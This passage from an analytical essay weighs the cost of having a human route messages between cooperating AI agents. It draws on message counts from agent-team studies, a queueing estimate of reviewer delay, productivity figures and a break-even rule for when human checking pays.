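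This is a worst case in one respect, since it assumes that the agents can do nothing useful while the person reads. The delay also matters less for work that can't be divided among agents. For instance, the planning tasks where every team did worse than a single agent should go to a single agent, so there would be no messages between agents to delay.

### What real teams would send

How fast messages arrive depends on the team and the task. In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) recorded 1,902 runs by teams of coding agents. In one task, the agents had to combine different parts of the specification for a single Python function. Two agents sent an average of 6.1 messages per run, four sent 28.5, and eight sent 71.3, almost twelve times as many as two. If a human router took a minute to read each message, a run with eight agents would require over an hour of reading.

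Overstaffing caused part of this. The specification had only four parts, so four agents in each eight-agent team had no part. Those agents sent 62% of the messages because they had to ask the others for everything. A manager could save the router a lot of time by using fewer agents.

The number of messages doesn't grow indefinitely with team size. On a job with sixteen steps, teams of eight and sixteen agents both sent about 47 messages. The larger teams had largely switched from writing to individual agents to messaging everyone at once. A human router has to read such a message only once, but an error in it reaches the whole team.

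Strict routing also rules out shared files, which can let agents coordinate using fewer tokens. When Destefanis and Aste required eight-agent teams to use shared files on the Python task, the agents produced about 42% fewer tokens. On a task where each agent passed its work to the next, the same rule increased token output by about 10%.

The X-ray study shows how many messages a much longer job might involve. Luthra and colleagues counted 3,974 messages from agents over the three experiments, which lasted a little over 50 active hours in total. The lead agent sent 3,326 and the four specialists sent 648.

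The published totals don't separate the lead agent's messages to the scientist, which need no router, from its messages to the specialists. The load on a router depends on how many of the lead's messages went to the specialists. The table again assumes that the person can clear 60 messages an hour.

| Share of the lead's messages that went to other agents | Messages to route per hour | Mean time through the router |
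|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 1.3 minutes |
| Half | 46 | about 4 minutes |
| All | 79 | The backlog keeps growing |

The estimate of 13 is certainly too low, because the lead's job was to assign tasks to the specialists. If half of the lead's messages went to them, the router would have had about 38 hours of reading in a 50-hour job, which is above the 70% mark. A minute per message may also be too little, since roughly two thirds of the messages involved some interpretation or judgement. The rest were mostly routine relays and acknowledgements, which a program could have forwarded.

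The scientist also had to write 820 messages of their own and watch plots, and 38 hours of routing would have left much less time for both.

Routing would have slowed the experiments too. When the scientist approved a change to the running experiment, the first measurement under that change came a median of 12 minutes later. If each change took four messages between agents, a four-minute wait per message would add 16 minutes, more than doubling that time.

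### Measured gains and losses

None of these sources compares a routed team with an unrouted one doing the same work, so the measured figures are all indirect.

The closest evidence on the effect of this delay is Anthropic's finding that auto mode users produce about 25% more pull requests. If permission prompts caused the whole difference, the other users were producing a fifth fewer pull requests than they could have. But the comparison is observational, and people who adopt auto mode may be keener users with more work to hand over. A count of pull requests also doesn't show whether the extra ones were any good. The prompts concerned actions rather than messages, and a person routing messages in a busy team could be interrupted much more often.

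Luthra and colleagues report a larger gain from a team of agents whose messages no human routed. Setting up a basic autonomous experiment at their X-ray facility used to take about six hours, by their rough estimate, and such experiments typically needed three experts. One scientist working with the agents did it in 100 to 133 minutes. Much of the gain probably came from having agents write the code, whether or not a human routed their messages.

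Large speed gains are possible even when humans review AI's work. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, AI generates three quarters of Google's new code and human developers review it. Google also says that agents and developers working together finished one complex code migration six times as fast as they could have a year earlier. By Amdahl's law, any part of the job that got no faster can have taken at most a sixth of the original time. But this was only one project, and Google chose to publicise it.

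Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This figure shouldn't be used in Amdahl's law because it counts changes rather than time, and a person's contribution could be one sentence or a day's work. It does suggest that the realistic alternative to a human router is usually a team that people still help in other ways, rather than one that runs alone.

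Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes validation as the new bottleneck in science, because agents may propose ideas faster than anyone can test them. The paper draws on conversations with ten of the laboratory's own researchers and engineers, so this is informed opinion from people who build such agents. It also concerns finished ideas more than messages between agents.

Too much checking can stop the work. Adomaitis, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, describes a team of agents that spent two weeks building a large piece of software with little human involvement. The agents went in loops while every intermediate result had to be perfect before the next step could begin. They made progress only once they were allowed to produce good-enough code and fix it later. The checking seems to have been mostly automatic, so a slower human check at every step would presumably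 have done no better.

### When the delay is worth it

An hour's delay is cheap if it prevents a mistake that nobody can undo. Whether to route a message depends on four quantities:

- *c*, the cost of routing the message, including the person's time and the delay to the work;
- *p*, the chance that the message contains a serious error;
- *h*, the chance that the person catches the error;
- *L*, the loss that catching it before delivery would prevent.

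Routing pays if *p* × *h* × *L* is greater than *c*, or

*L* > *c* / (*ph*).

*L* should include only harm that a later check wouldn't prevent. The rule doesn't count errors that the router adds, which make routing less attractive.

Suppose the person's time costs $1 a minute and each hour of delay costs the project $12. A message that takes a minute to read and ten minutes to get through the router then costs $3. If one message in 200 contains a serious error and the person catches 40% of them, they catch one error per 500 messages on average, so routing breaks even if each caught error would have cost the project $1,500.

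While the program is still a draft, the wrong request limit in the exchange-rate job would cost too little to justify routing the message through a human. The first realistic test would probably fail, and the agents would have to rewrite some code, at a cost of perhaps $100. Routing the message costs $3 and saves 20 cents on average.

Suppose a sales agent writes to a supplier's agent, and a message that reveals another customer's prices would cost the firm $50,000. With the same error and catch rates, routing the message through a person saves $100 on average and still costs $3. Routing would still save more than it costs if the person caught only 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, and each message took an hour to get through. The average saving would be $34 and the cost $13.

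The chance of an error matters as much as the size of the loss. In another of Destefanis and Aste's tasks, eight agents each wrote one step of an invoice calculation, and all ten runs failed over whether to round at each step or once at the end. The agents discussed rounding in every run but never agreed. If a message about an open disagreement has an even chance of containing a serious error, the break-even loss falls from $1,500 to $15. A few minutes of a person's time would have been worth paying for, provided the person knew the right answer.

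For a busy router, however, the $3 cost is too low because each message also delays the ones behind it. In the queue model, one more message an hour adds *m*/(*m* − *a*)² hours of waiting across all messages. That is four minutes at 30 messages an hour but 100 minutes at 54, of which the new message accounts for ten. At that rate the extra message costs $21, and the break-even loss rises to $10,500. Removing routine messages from the queue therefore makes it much cheaper to check the important ones.

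Better agents make fewer serious errors, which weakens the case for routing their messages through a human. If only one message in 2,000 contained a serious error, the original break-even loss would rise from $1,500 to $15,000. But organisations also tend to give better agents more authority, which makes the remaining errors more expensive.

In the X-ray experiments, delays and mistakes can both be serious. Time on the instrument is scarce, so an idle hour is a significant loss, but a measurement can also permanently alter the sample. The scientist would do better to check the few instructions that could damage the sample than to hold up everything the agents write.

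The rule uses averages, so a one-in-200 chance of losing $50,000 counts the same as a certain loss of $250. A small firm that couldn't survive losing $50,000 should be willing to pay for checks that cost more than they save on average.
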